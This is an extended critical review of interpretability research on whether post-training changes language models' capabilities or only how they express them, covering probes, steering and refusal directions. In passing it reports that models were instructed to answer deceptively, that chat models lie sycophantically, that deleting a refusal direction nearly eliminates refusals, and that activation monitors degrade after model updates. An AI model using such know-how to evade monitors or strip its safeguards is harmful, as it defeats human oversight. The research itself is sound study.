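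By a rough calculation, choosing the layer on the test questions could inflate the probe's score by a few percentage points. If the probe's true accuracy on OpenBookQA's 500 questions were 75% at every layer, its score at any one layer would have a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 percentage points. If the errors at the 60 layers were independent, the best score would average about 79.5%, or 2.3 standard deviations too high. If the 60 similar layers behaved more like five independent ones, the inflation would still be a little over 2 points, about as large as the drop in OpenBookQA probe accuracy during post-training. The inflation could also differ between checkpoints, since fine-tuning may make the layers more or less alike.

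In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) fitted their probes on a third of the examples, used another third to choose the layer, and reported accuracy on the rest. When they reran the procedure, the chosen layer changed for 10 of their 16 models, so the choice depends partly on chance.

A probe's low accuracy can't establish that a model lacks a capability. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe can fail because it was fitted badly, so its failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

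### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model's predictions depend on the property being probed. Testing that requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. The early experiments in Belinkov's review had mixed results. Elazar and others erased the directions that probes used to read grammatical properties, and found that erasing a property with high probe accuracy didn't necessarily make word prediction much worse. Giulianelli and others used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust the hidden states, and the model got better at agreement.

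Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a case where the right method is known. They trained small networks with only two layers on balanced strings such as "([{}])", where closing a bracket correctly means finding the latest one still open. A linear probe could read the nesting depth moderately well, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further experiments in the paper suggest that depth still helps the network compute where to attend.

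Larger models show a similar mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a chat model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could likewise read relations between concepts in all four models tested, but the directions had little effect on the output of one of them, Qwen3 14B.

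The Baichuan study is further than these experiments from showing that the model uses the direction the probe finds, because its probe readings and written answers come from different prompts. Even if the model were shown to use that direction for its "correct or wrong" verdicts, it might not use it when choosing among the options.

### Losing the answer between state and choice

If a probe finds the right answer on questions where the model gives a wrong one, that doesn't necessarily mean the model had the answer and lost it before producing its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe of the final layer was right on 73.9% of the trials where the model chose wrongly, and takes this to support the hypothesis that the answer was "present but not used".

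Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why that doesn't follow. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state, S the list of scores the model gives to the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. Write H(Z|R) for the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal reader of R. Then

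H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ).

This holds because the model computes S from R, so S adds no information about Z once R is known, and H(Z|R) = H(Z|R,S). Conditioning on S alone can't reduce the uncertainty about Z, so H(Z|R,S) ≤ H(Z|S). The same reasoning applies to the step from S to Ẑ.

The inequality separates two places where a model can lose information. The scores may lack something that the hidden state contains, or the scores may contain it and picking a single answer may discard it. Comparing a probe with the model's answers compares only the two ends, R and Ẑ, so it can't show at which step the information was lost.

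In their counterexample, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state R equals Z, and the model's scores for the two answers are (0, Z − 2).

| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice | Probability it gives to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 27% |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe of R gives the correct answer in all of those cases. But the second score also determines the answer, since it is −2 for one answer and −1 for the other. H(Z|R) and H(Z|S) are therefore both zero, while H(Z|Ẑ) is one bit, so the information about Z is lost only at the final choice. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make the model right every time.

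The example partly supports the Baichuan study, because a tiny adjustment takes the model from 50% to 100% accuracy, as one would expect if post-training only improved expression. But it also weakens the paper's explanation of the gap, which is that hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than the output does. To support that explanation, Yan and colleagues would have to compare the probe with a classifier fitted to the model's scores.

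Ravulapalli and Chadha tried such a comparison on Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model with 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt listed six arbitrary word pairs, such as "river: paint", and later asked for the word paired with one of the listed words. They fitted one decoder to the model's final hidden states and another to its scores for the 25 possible answers. They then compared the two decoders' log loss on prompts with new wording. Log loss penalizes a decoder for giving the correct answer a low probability.

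On the 193 errors of the final checkpoint, the score decoder did better by 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0.179 better to 0.162 worse, so the hidden state had no detectable advantage. After only 1,000 training steps, the score decoder was better by 1.811. The inequality guarantees that the hidden state contains at least as much information as the scores, so this large difference must come from how well the fitted decoders work. It shows that they can fall far short of extracting all the available information.

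I would put little weight on the null result at the final checkpoint.

The state decoder got 14.0% of those errors right and the score decoder 18.1%, while guessing among the six listed words would get 16.7%. Because both decoders performed near chance, comparing them can't show whether information is lost between the state and the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha point to the new wording and the small training set, with only 20 examples per answer, as possible reasons for the poor results. In another of their experiments, a probe at a selected layer recovered the right word on 95.3% of the final checkpoint's failures, so the answer was usually readable somewhere in the network.

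The correct word had the second-highest score in 43 of the 193 late errors, compared with 12 of 232 errors after 1,000 steps. Near misses like the one in the counterexample therefore became more common, but most errors were not near misses. In a separate test, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. The probe often recovered the value when a model got it wrong, but it never outperformed the model's own scores.

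### Recognizing an answer and producing one

The Baichuan probe is given the answer options, so its accuracy could overstate what the model can do even if the probe read exactly what the model uses. Suppose the question is "What is 47 × 83?" and the options are 3,901, 3,904, 3,896 and 3,908. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the product must end in 1, and only 3,901 does. If the model's hidden states track last digits, the probe could pick 3,901 even if the model cannot multiply the two numbers. Without the options, the model could not get the answer from the last digit alone.

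Ravulapalli and Chadha found a related weakness when they probed for values that a model has to work out. In a task where the contents of boxes change as the text goes on, the probe mostly picked up what the prompt had stated. It read the initial contents with 54 to 87% accuracy but the current contents with at most 29%.

The difference is larger for proofs. To check a proof, a model only has to verify that each line follows from earlier ones, but to find one it may have to search many sequences of moves. With ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A model could recognize every valid proof without ever finding one, and the Baichuan measure would still put its capability at 100%.

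Recognition is also a useful capability, since a model that recognizes valid proofs can filter its own attempts. But filtering only helps if at least one attempt is valid, and the probe doesn't measure how often that happens. The premise is therefore much more plausible if "capability" means telling right from wrong among supplied answers. If a model remains equally good at this after post-training, that doesn't show that its ability to write proofs or programs is also unchanged.

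### Random networks and steering

Defenders of probing have better evidence than accuracy alone. The Baichuan probe starts out no better than guessing, and Zhang and others report near-chance results for randomly initialized networks. These question-answering probes evidently depend on something that training provides, unlike part-of-speech probes, which do well on untrained layers. The question-answering probes are therefore unlikely to be answering the questions by themselves. They may still rely on shortcuts, because a superficial feature of the answers may become easy to read only after some training.

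Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari used the same task of recalling word pairs to test for one kind of shortcut. They kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only the word in the question. A probe that only detected which words were present, or which came last, would do no better than guessing among the listed answers. Their probes beat that baseline on 15 of 16 models, by 37 points on average across all 16.

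The defenders' best evidence comes from steering, or adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the hidden state from the model's answer toward the probe's and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did not use the correct answer to choose the direction for a test question. On Pythia-1.4B, this repaired 1.9% of failures early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end, when a push of the same size in a wrong direction repaired 7.7%.

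Steering can also make right answers wrong, so accuracy over all questions is a fairer test. Steering lowered this accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% after 8,000 training steps, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of pretraining.

By the end of pretraining, a probe can read an answer from the model's activations that is often right, and shifting the activations toward that answer can lead the later layers to output it correctly. The second result is evidence that probe accuracy alone doesn't provide. Together, they show that many failures on these questions aren't caused by a complete absence of the answer.

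Repairing failures by steering along this direction doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering. The growth in repairs also doesn't show that a capability was becoming easier to express. A comparison with other steering targets, using directions built from the probe's weights, shows why. The last three columns of the table give the number of failures repaired.

| Training step | Failures | Toward the correct word | Toward the probe's word | Random direction |
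|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

After 8,000 steps, steering toward the correct word already repaired 80% of failures. The experimenters supplied the answer in those trials, so the repairs show that they could control the output from that layer, not that the model knew the word. Much of the later growth could come from the probe picking better targets. The saved results don't include how often the probe's target was right, so they can't be used to distinguish better targets from changes in how the model responds to steering.

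The effect also varies between models and tasks. Steering raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points across eight models in *Legible Failures*, but by only 4 on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where even the correct target repaired 18% of failures. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which steering failed to correct errors that probes had detected. In the word-pair task, the prompt always contains the answer, so a repair restores something the model has just read, which is very different from science knowledge or the ability to solve a new problem.

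A comparable test of the Baichuan claim would be to steer the base model along the probe's direction on ARC-Challenge and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement in written answers the steering recovers. Yan and colleagues report no such experiment.

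## What it means for capability to stay stable

The second premise of the Baichuan argument is that probe accuracy stays roughly level through SFT and RLHF. Accuracy is only one of several things that can stay the same between two checkpoints:

1. **Same score.** The probe gets the same percentage of questions right.
2. **Same items.** It gets the same individual questions right.
3. **Same direction.** A probe fitted on the earlier checkpoint still works on the later one.
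4. **Same location.** The same parts of the network do the work.

The layers that encode a fact, the direction that represents it and the probe's score can change separately. A network might keep a fact in the same layers but encode it along a new direction, or keep the direction and get better at separating true statements from false ones along it. Yan and colleagues mostly measured the score, but their conclusion that pretraining fixes capability seems to need more than an unchanged score.

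### Scores and individual questions

Two checkpoints can each get 80 of 100 questions right and still differ on as many as 40 of them. They differ on none if they miss the same 20, on 40 if they miss entirely different questions, and on about 32 if their mistakes are unrelated. In the Baichuan study, scores stayed level, but the share of results that changed between successive checkpoints jumped when SFT began. That could be harmless flipping on borderline questions, or the model could be getting better at chemistry and worse at history, for example. The overall rate of change isn't enough to tell which.

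Scores are also imprecise. The study's statistical test for ARC-Challenge used 300 questions. At an accuracy of 79%, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21/300), or 2.35 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions whose results change add noise. If 30 of the 300 results change, 15 in each direction, the measured difference is zero, with a standard error of √30/300, or 1.8 points. The true difference could still be about 3.6 points in either direction. With that standard error, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real 3-point drop more than 60% of the time.

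Finding no trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. To show that two checkpoints are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, say 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If a tenth of the results change between checkpoints, a 2-point margin requires roughly 960 questions, even when the measured difference is zero. Yan and colleagues set no such margin. Their RACE test is large enough, with 3,451 questions, and probe accuracy on it fell only from 79.42% to 78.94% between the second and third epochs of SFT. But those are neighbouring epochs of a single stage, and the later RACE rows are unreliable.

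The Baichuan table has a bigger gap, which is that it starts at the second epoch of SFT and so omits the change from the base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured that change in another model, OLMo-2-7B, using their task of recalling which word the prompt had paired with another. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed about level through DPO and RLVR. The model itself failed 194 of 400 trials before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. With 400 trials per checkpoint, the rise in probe accuracy is about seven standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it.

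The Baichuan measure of capability is also the accuracy of a linear probe, so by that measure capability rose at SFT. This holds even if the base model already encoded the pairs and SFT only made them easier for a linear probe to read. That may be what happened, since Ravulapalli and Chadha say the comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation.

The result is also limited to one model family and one seed. It compares public checkpoints, which doesn't isolate the effect of any particular training objective, and the public release omits the raw data. SFT on long prompts and answers might improve recall from the prompt without adding stored knowledge. On HalluQA, Baichuan's classifier showed no comparable jump.

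### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can test whether a direction has moved by comparing two kinds of probe. They fit one probe on a single checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a frozen probe), and they fit a new one on each checkpoint (a refitted probe). If the frozen probe keeps working, the direction has not moved. If it fails but the refitted probe works, the information is still linearly readable, but along a different direction. If both fail, the information is either harder to read linearly or gone.

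The Baichuan probe is refitted at every checkpoint, with a new PCA direction, sign and choice of layer. Its accuracy could therefore stay constant even if the direction changed a lot.

For simple facts, the direction seems to stay the same after post-training. Du and colleagues fitted truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to its post-trained versions. They tested each dataset in the table with a probe fitted on the other five. The figures are accuracies in percent, and "Instruct" is the fully post-trained version.

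| Test dataset | Base probe, base model | Base probe, Instruct model | Instruct probe, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 95.91 | 94.65 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 98.94 | 95.18 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 92.18 | 88.73 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.46 | 98.75 |
| Element symbols | 92.02 | 95.13 | 96.18 |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.05 | 80.86 | 82.47 |

On the Instruct model, the frozen base probe does about as well as the model's own probe, and better on three datasets. Du and colleagues also used the base probe's direction to flip the Instruct model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, its effect differed by at most 0.04 from that of the Instruct model's own direction.

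The cities row shows that a stable direction does not guarantee a stable capability. The same probe gets 81% on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. The direction hardly changed, but post-training made the hidden states of true and false statements much easier to tell apart along it. The cities result is an exception, since the frozen probe's accuracy on the other five datasets changed by only −0.7 to +3.8 points. Still, if probe accuracy measures capability, the cities result is a gain in capability.

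Other directions move more easily. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful or contained personal data. Duan then updated the models and scored the frozen probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Light fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision, which is meant to preserve behaviour, caused a drop that large in about 2% of cases.

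In 42 cases, Duan also refitted the probe on the updated model, which recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Labels weren't necessary, because mapping the updated model's hidden states back onto the original model's, using pairs of states from the same prompts, was enough to repair all 111 probes that needed it. So the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. But these models had already been through post-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the larger step from base model to chat model.

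Reinforcement learning can also make a frozen probe less accurate, and in one run refitting helped much less. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of OLMo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. With ten word pairs in the prompt, the model's recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but they detected no trend in a probe's results on held-out examples. Taken at face value, these results reverse the Baichuan pattern, since the model got worse at giving an answer that a probe could still read. However, the drop from 177 to 153 correct out of 300 is only about two standard errors if the samples were independent, and it comes from a single run.

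The "no trend" result is also hard to reconcile with a downward trend in the same paper. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a refitted probe fell from 0.864 to 0.792, with p = 0.012. The two results may come from different sets of checkpoints, since the paper describes five steps of the run but the p-values fit a series of seven. With only five checkpoints, a rank-correlation test can't reach the 5% level unless accuracy rises or falls at every step, so it could easily miss a real decline.

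If the second result is right, refitting recovered only about half of what the frozen probe lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the rest as lost information, because the two probes can't distinguish a rotation of the hidden states from a loss of information.

### The same parts of the network

Du and colleagues also looked at where a model stores the knowledge it uses to judge a statement. They ran the model on a true statement and a false one that differed only in their subject, such as Paris or Seattle. Then they ran the false statement again with the hidden state at one layer and position replaced by the one from the true statement, and recorded how far the verdict shifted toward "TRUE". Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map of which ones influence the verdict.

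For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the base model's map and the Instruct model's ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 across seven datasets. With an SFT-only version's map, it ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The correlation was just as high on the one dataset made up of facts from the SFT data.

These figures somewhat overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. The maps therefore agree exactly wherever the influence is weak in both models. Even so, individual points on two datasets differed by half of the full scale. But the evidence still seems to support the main finding that influence concentrates on the subject, the object and the last token both before and after post-training.

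In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did something similar for mathematics, switching off one layer at a time. They set the layer's weights to zero, so the hidden state passed through it unchanged. They tested four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained with RLVR, and one trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

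Layer 23 was the critical layer for mathematics in all four versions of Qwen, while Llama had two, layers 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 60 to 80%, although Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing a layer cut accuracy by 10 to 30% at worst, and there was apparently no comparable critical layer. That fits the Baichuan team's experiment, in which deleting a layer barely changed the score on a broad test of knowledge.

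This is good evidence that post-training doesn't move mathematical reasoning to a different part of the network, as expected, since post-training usually changes the base model's weights only a little. But the test is coarse. Each of these layers has more than 200 million weights, and post-training could change what a layer computes without making it any less essential. Post-trained models are often much better at mathematics than their base models, so performance can change a lot even when the location doesn't.

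### Refusal, sycophancy and feature drift

Refusal is the clearest case of a direction that changes. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction the same way as the truth direction, but from harmful and harmless prompts. The base model's refusal direction had very low similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct models. The Instruct model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states reduced that to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%.

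The break between the base and fine-tuned models is only partial, since adding the base model's direction to the SFT-only model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, though the same direction made the Instruct model refuse only 8%. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it had less of a refusal mechanism to find.

Du and colleagues found that hidden states from the base model almost always worked when inserted into a post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old knowledge representations and develops new ones. The new ones would encode the same facts differently, since the experiment used facts that the base model could already judge.

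Even the truth direction is less stable once "truth" covers more than simple facts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model answers a science question and then switches its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers another. They fitted probes on other kinds of true and false statements, including factual, logical and fictional ones, and tested whether these probes could detect the switches. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, the AUC was 0.74. In the chat versions it was 0.59 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

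These probes were refitted, so a simple rotation of the whole space can't explain the drop. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together detected every one of them well, so the chat model still represents sycophantic lying. But that representation has moved further from the model's representation of plain falsehood. Ying and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, which is plausible, though comparing probes can't establish it.

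Some of these changes may be new uses of features the base model already had. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on base models, which gave a dictionary of 65,536 features for each layer they studied, and applied them to the matching chat models. The dictionaries still worked fairly well, leaving 7 to 8% more of the variance unexplained than on the base models. But on tokens where the two models' hidden states differed noticeably, only 10 to 50% of the active features were the same.

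They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful prompts in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a refusal direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction rebuilt from the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70%.

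Galichin and colleagues' experiment shows that the base model already had many of the ingredients of refusal, and that post-training changed when they become active. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and doesn't need new ones, but I think the evidence is too weak to support that. The 64 features leave about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and that large remainder could include something the base dictionary lacks. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries can also partly reconstruct a direction that is new to the model.

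### How far each stage moves the representations

Most of these experiments compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they don't show which training stage caused the differences between them. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared stages directly by training Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less repetitive, or more or less sycophantic. For each behaviour, they found a small set of directions that captured most of the variation in the relevant neurons, and measured how much those directions overlapped with the base model's. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space.

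After SFT, the overlap averaged 0.745 and the angle averaged 25 degrees. After DPO from the same base model, they averaged 0.939 and 7.6 degrees. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while "reward optimization" mostly changes how the model uses what it inherited.

The controlled runs don't include RLHF with a reward model or RLVR, so the conclusion concerns DPO. DPO may also have changed the representations less because it changed behaviour less. On one behaviour score, the SFT runs meant to raise and lower sycophancy finished at 0.886 and 0.442, while the DPO runs finished at 0.370 and 0.342. A fair comparison would match the methods on how much they changed behaviour.

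Some change is also expected by chance, because two runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds don't produce identical networks. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used this variation as a baseline. They recorded which features of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two sets of links as the share of all links in either set that appear in only one.

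| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.7–6.2% | 3.4–3.8% |
| DPO (29 steps) | 3.2–3.6% | 3.0–3.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.4–3.9% | 3.5–3.9% |

SFT changed the network by much more than the variation between runs, while DPO's change was borderline. The reinforcement learning runs differed from the base model no more than they differed from one another, although accuracy on the training task improved. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection. They ran no equivalence test, the reinforcement learning was light, and a change shared by every run could be too small to distinguish from the variation. They also found that the features behind SFT's shift were no more important to the fine-tuned model than to the base model, so even a clear shift in the links doesn't show that the computation changed.

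The same ordering appears in the public Tulu 3 models, which went through larger-scale post-training. The links overlapped by 0.669 between the base and SFT models, by 0.796 between SFT and DPO, and by 0.906 or 0.958 between DPO and reinforcement learning, depending on the algorithm. Each stage has one checkpoint, so there are no reruns to compare these figures with.

The stages can also change a model in different ways. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective rank of the final hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If the variance were shared equally among 100 directions, the effective rank would be 100. In a related Tulu model, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. DPO therefore resembles SFT by this measure, whereas the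 two looked quite different in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a change in effective rank doesn't by itself mean that the model gained or lost ability.

The second premise therefore holds in a fairly narrow form. Once SFT is well under way, average probe accuracy on Baichuan's multiple-choice questions varies by only a few points on most benchmarks. The truth direction for simple facts and the layers that matter most for mathematics carry over from the base model. Refusal and the recall of word pairs do change, and where researchers separated the stages, much of the change came between the base model and SFT, a comparison the Baichuan table leaves out. The evidence for reinforcement learning is thinner. Light training left no detectable trace in one experiment, while the longer run on code made a frozen probe much less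 accurate. Researchers have done little to test whether models keep getting the same individual questions right.

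## Whether post-training changes the representation or the read-out

According to the Baichuan study, post-training mainly changes expression, which in precise terms is the read-out g. The read-out has changed if the model would now give a different answer from the same hidden state, whereas a change in the hidden state itself is a change in representation.

Other changes can look like better expression in a benchmark score. Fine-tuning can teach a format, change the style of an answer but not its content, make the model more or less willing to answer, or change its response bias (a tendency to give one answer whatever the question). None of these changes is evidence of whether the answer follows the information that a probe finds.

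The boundary between representation and read-out is also the experimenter's choice. If SFT changes what happens in layer 12, an experimenter who cuts the network at layer 8 will call this a new read-out, and one who cuts it at layer 20 will call it a new representation. The choice of token position matters too. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, the hidden states at the text can't depend on the question, and the model forms its answer at later positions.

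Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates response bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell two classes apart. Suppose a model judges whether a human or an AI wrote each of four texts, and its score is the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human". The two AI texts score −1 and −3, and the two human texts score −2 and −4. Every score is negative, so the model always answers "human" and gets half of them right. But if we pair each AI text with each human text, the AI text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The sensitivity is

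d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here z(0.75) is 0.67 and d′ is 0.95. Adding 1.5 to every score would make three answers right, but d′ would stay at 0.95 because the order is the same. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts, and no shift in response bias can produce that.

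### Wrappers and enhanced mechanisms

The idea that fine-tuning adds a thin layer to existing abilities is older than the Baichuan study. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some cases, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call such a small, localized addition a wrapper.

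Several tests supported this description. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, and a linear probe could still read the count. The probe's accuracy dropped only when fine-tuning used a larger learning rate and pretraining had included little training on b.

Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models put twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned models reached 44% and 56% and the control reached 31%, so some of the suppressed ability had survived. But the counting tasks made it easy to reuse an old ability, and the paper defines a capability as something a linear read-out can recover at some layer.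 That definition is close to the first premise of the Baichuan argument, so these results can't independently support it.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave a larger model, Llama-7B, a list of the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and asked what one of them contained. The base model got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, though neither had been trained on the box task.

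In the base model, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between positions. With every other head's output fixed at its average, these heads alone matched the base model's 66% accuracy. The same heads reached 72 to 73% in the arithmetic models, which is 88 to 89% of those models' full accuracy. In a chat model fine-tuned on user conversations, they recovered 97% of full accuracy. When the team copied the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name from an arithmetic model into the base model, the base model's accuracy rose to match the arithmetic model's.

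This is good evidence that fine-tuning built on a mechanism from pretraining, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning only helped the models express an ability they already had. The arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, and the shared heads passed on better information about where the object was. A model that finds the right box more often because it has better information about the object's location has improved at the task, even if it uses the same method.

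### Judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probe results with model answers for six base models from four developers, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, and for their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock gave base and post-trained models the same plain prompt and scored their preference between the two answer words, averaged over both orders of the options. This removes most differences in format and style.

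Probes at two thirds of the network's depth separated the classes well. Their median d′ was 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. The models' own answers separated the classes much less well. Each cell below gives the d′ of the base model's answers, then the d′ of the final post-trained model's answers.

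| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 / −0.72 | 0.48 / −0.34 | 0.01 / −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 / −0.81 | −0.02 / 0.07 | 1.64 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 / −0.80 | −0.36 / −1.01 | 0.55 / −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 / 0.28 | −0.14 / −0.45 | −0.12 / −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 / −0.70 | 0.07 / −0.07 | 0.43 / −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 / −0.05 | 0.60 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.39 |

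Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change across model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11), or −0.29 when two more wordings of the prompt were included. The individual comparisons are less dependable, since d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18.

The average also mixes two kinds of change. Gemma 3 12B lost much of its ability to sort the textbook summaries. OLMo 2 went from almost no discrimination on them to −0.44, so it became more sensitive to authorship, but in the wrong direction. Most of the change was in the graded preference and wouldn't be visible in the answers themselves, because in 23 of the 36 model and corpus conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

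Classifiers that only count words did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and AUCs of at least 0.99 on the other two corpora. Even a probe on the averaged input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. The probes therefore show that the hidden states preserve differences in vocabulary and style, but not that pretraining produced a concept of AI authorship that the models failed to express in their output.

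There may be no single concept of AI authorship for a probe to read. A probe fitted on the newspaper segments tended to sort the chats the wrong way round, because features that mark AI writing in one kind of text can mark human writing in another. In the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, even though the AI messages were less formal than the human ones.

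For the models with public checkpoints from each stage, most of the change came at SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and stayed between −0.46 and −0.44 through DPO and RLVR. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed near zero. One exception was the conversational version of OLMo 3, whose d′ on the chats fell at DPO.

With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the summaries. The post-trained model still had a lower d′ than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

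Post-training also changed how strongly models responded to the stated share of AI texts. If the prompt raised that share from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Some of the increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general, and the size of the shift depended on the wording.

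### Model stitching

To find which layers carry the change, Laubrock built hybrids of the base and SFT models, a method known as model stitching:

1. Run the prompt through the first few layers of one checkpoint.
2. Pass the hidden states at all positions, unchanged, to the remaining layers of the other checkpoint.
3. Measure the d′ of the hybrid's answers.
4. Repeat with the cut at different depths and with the two checkpoints swapped.

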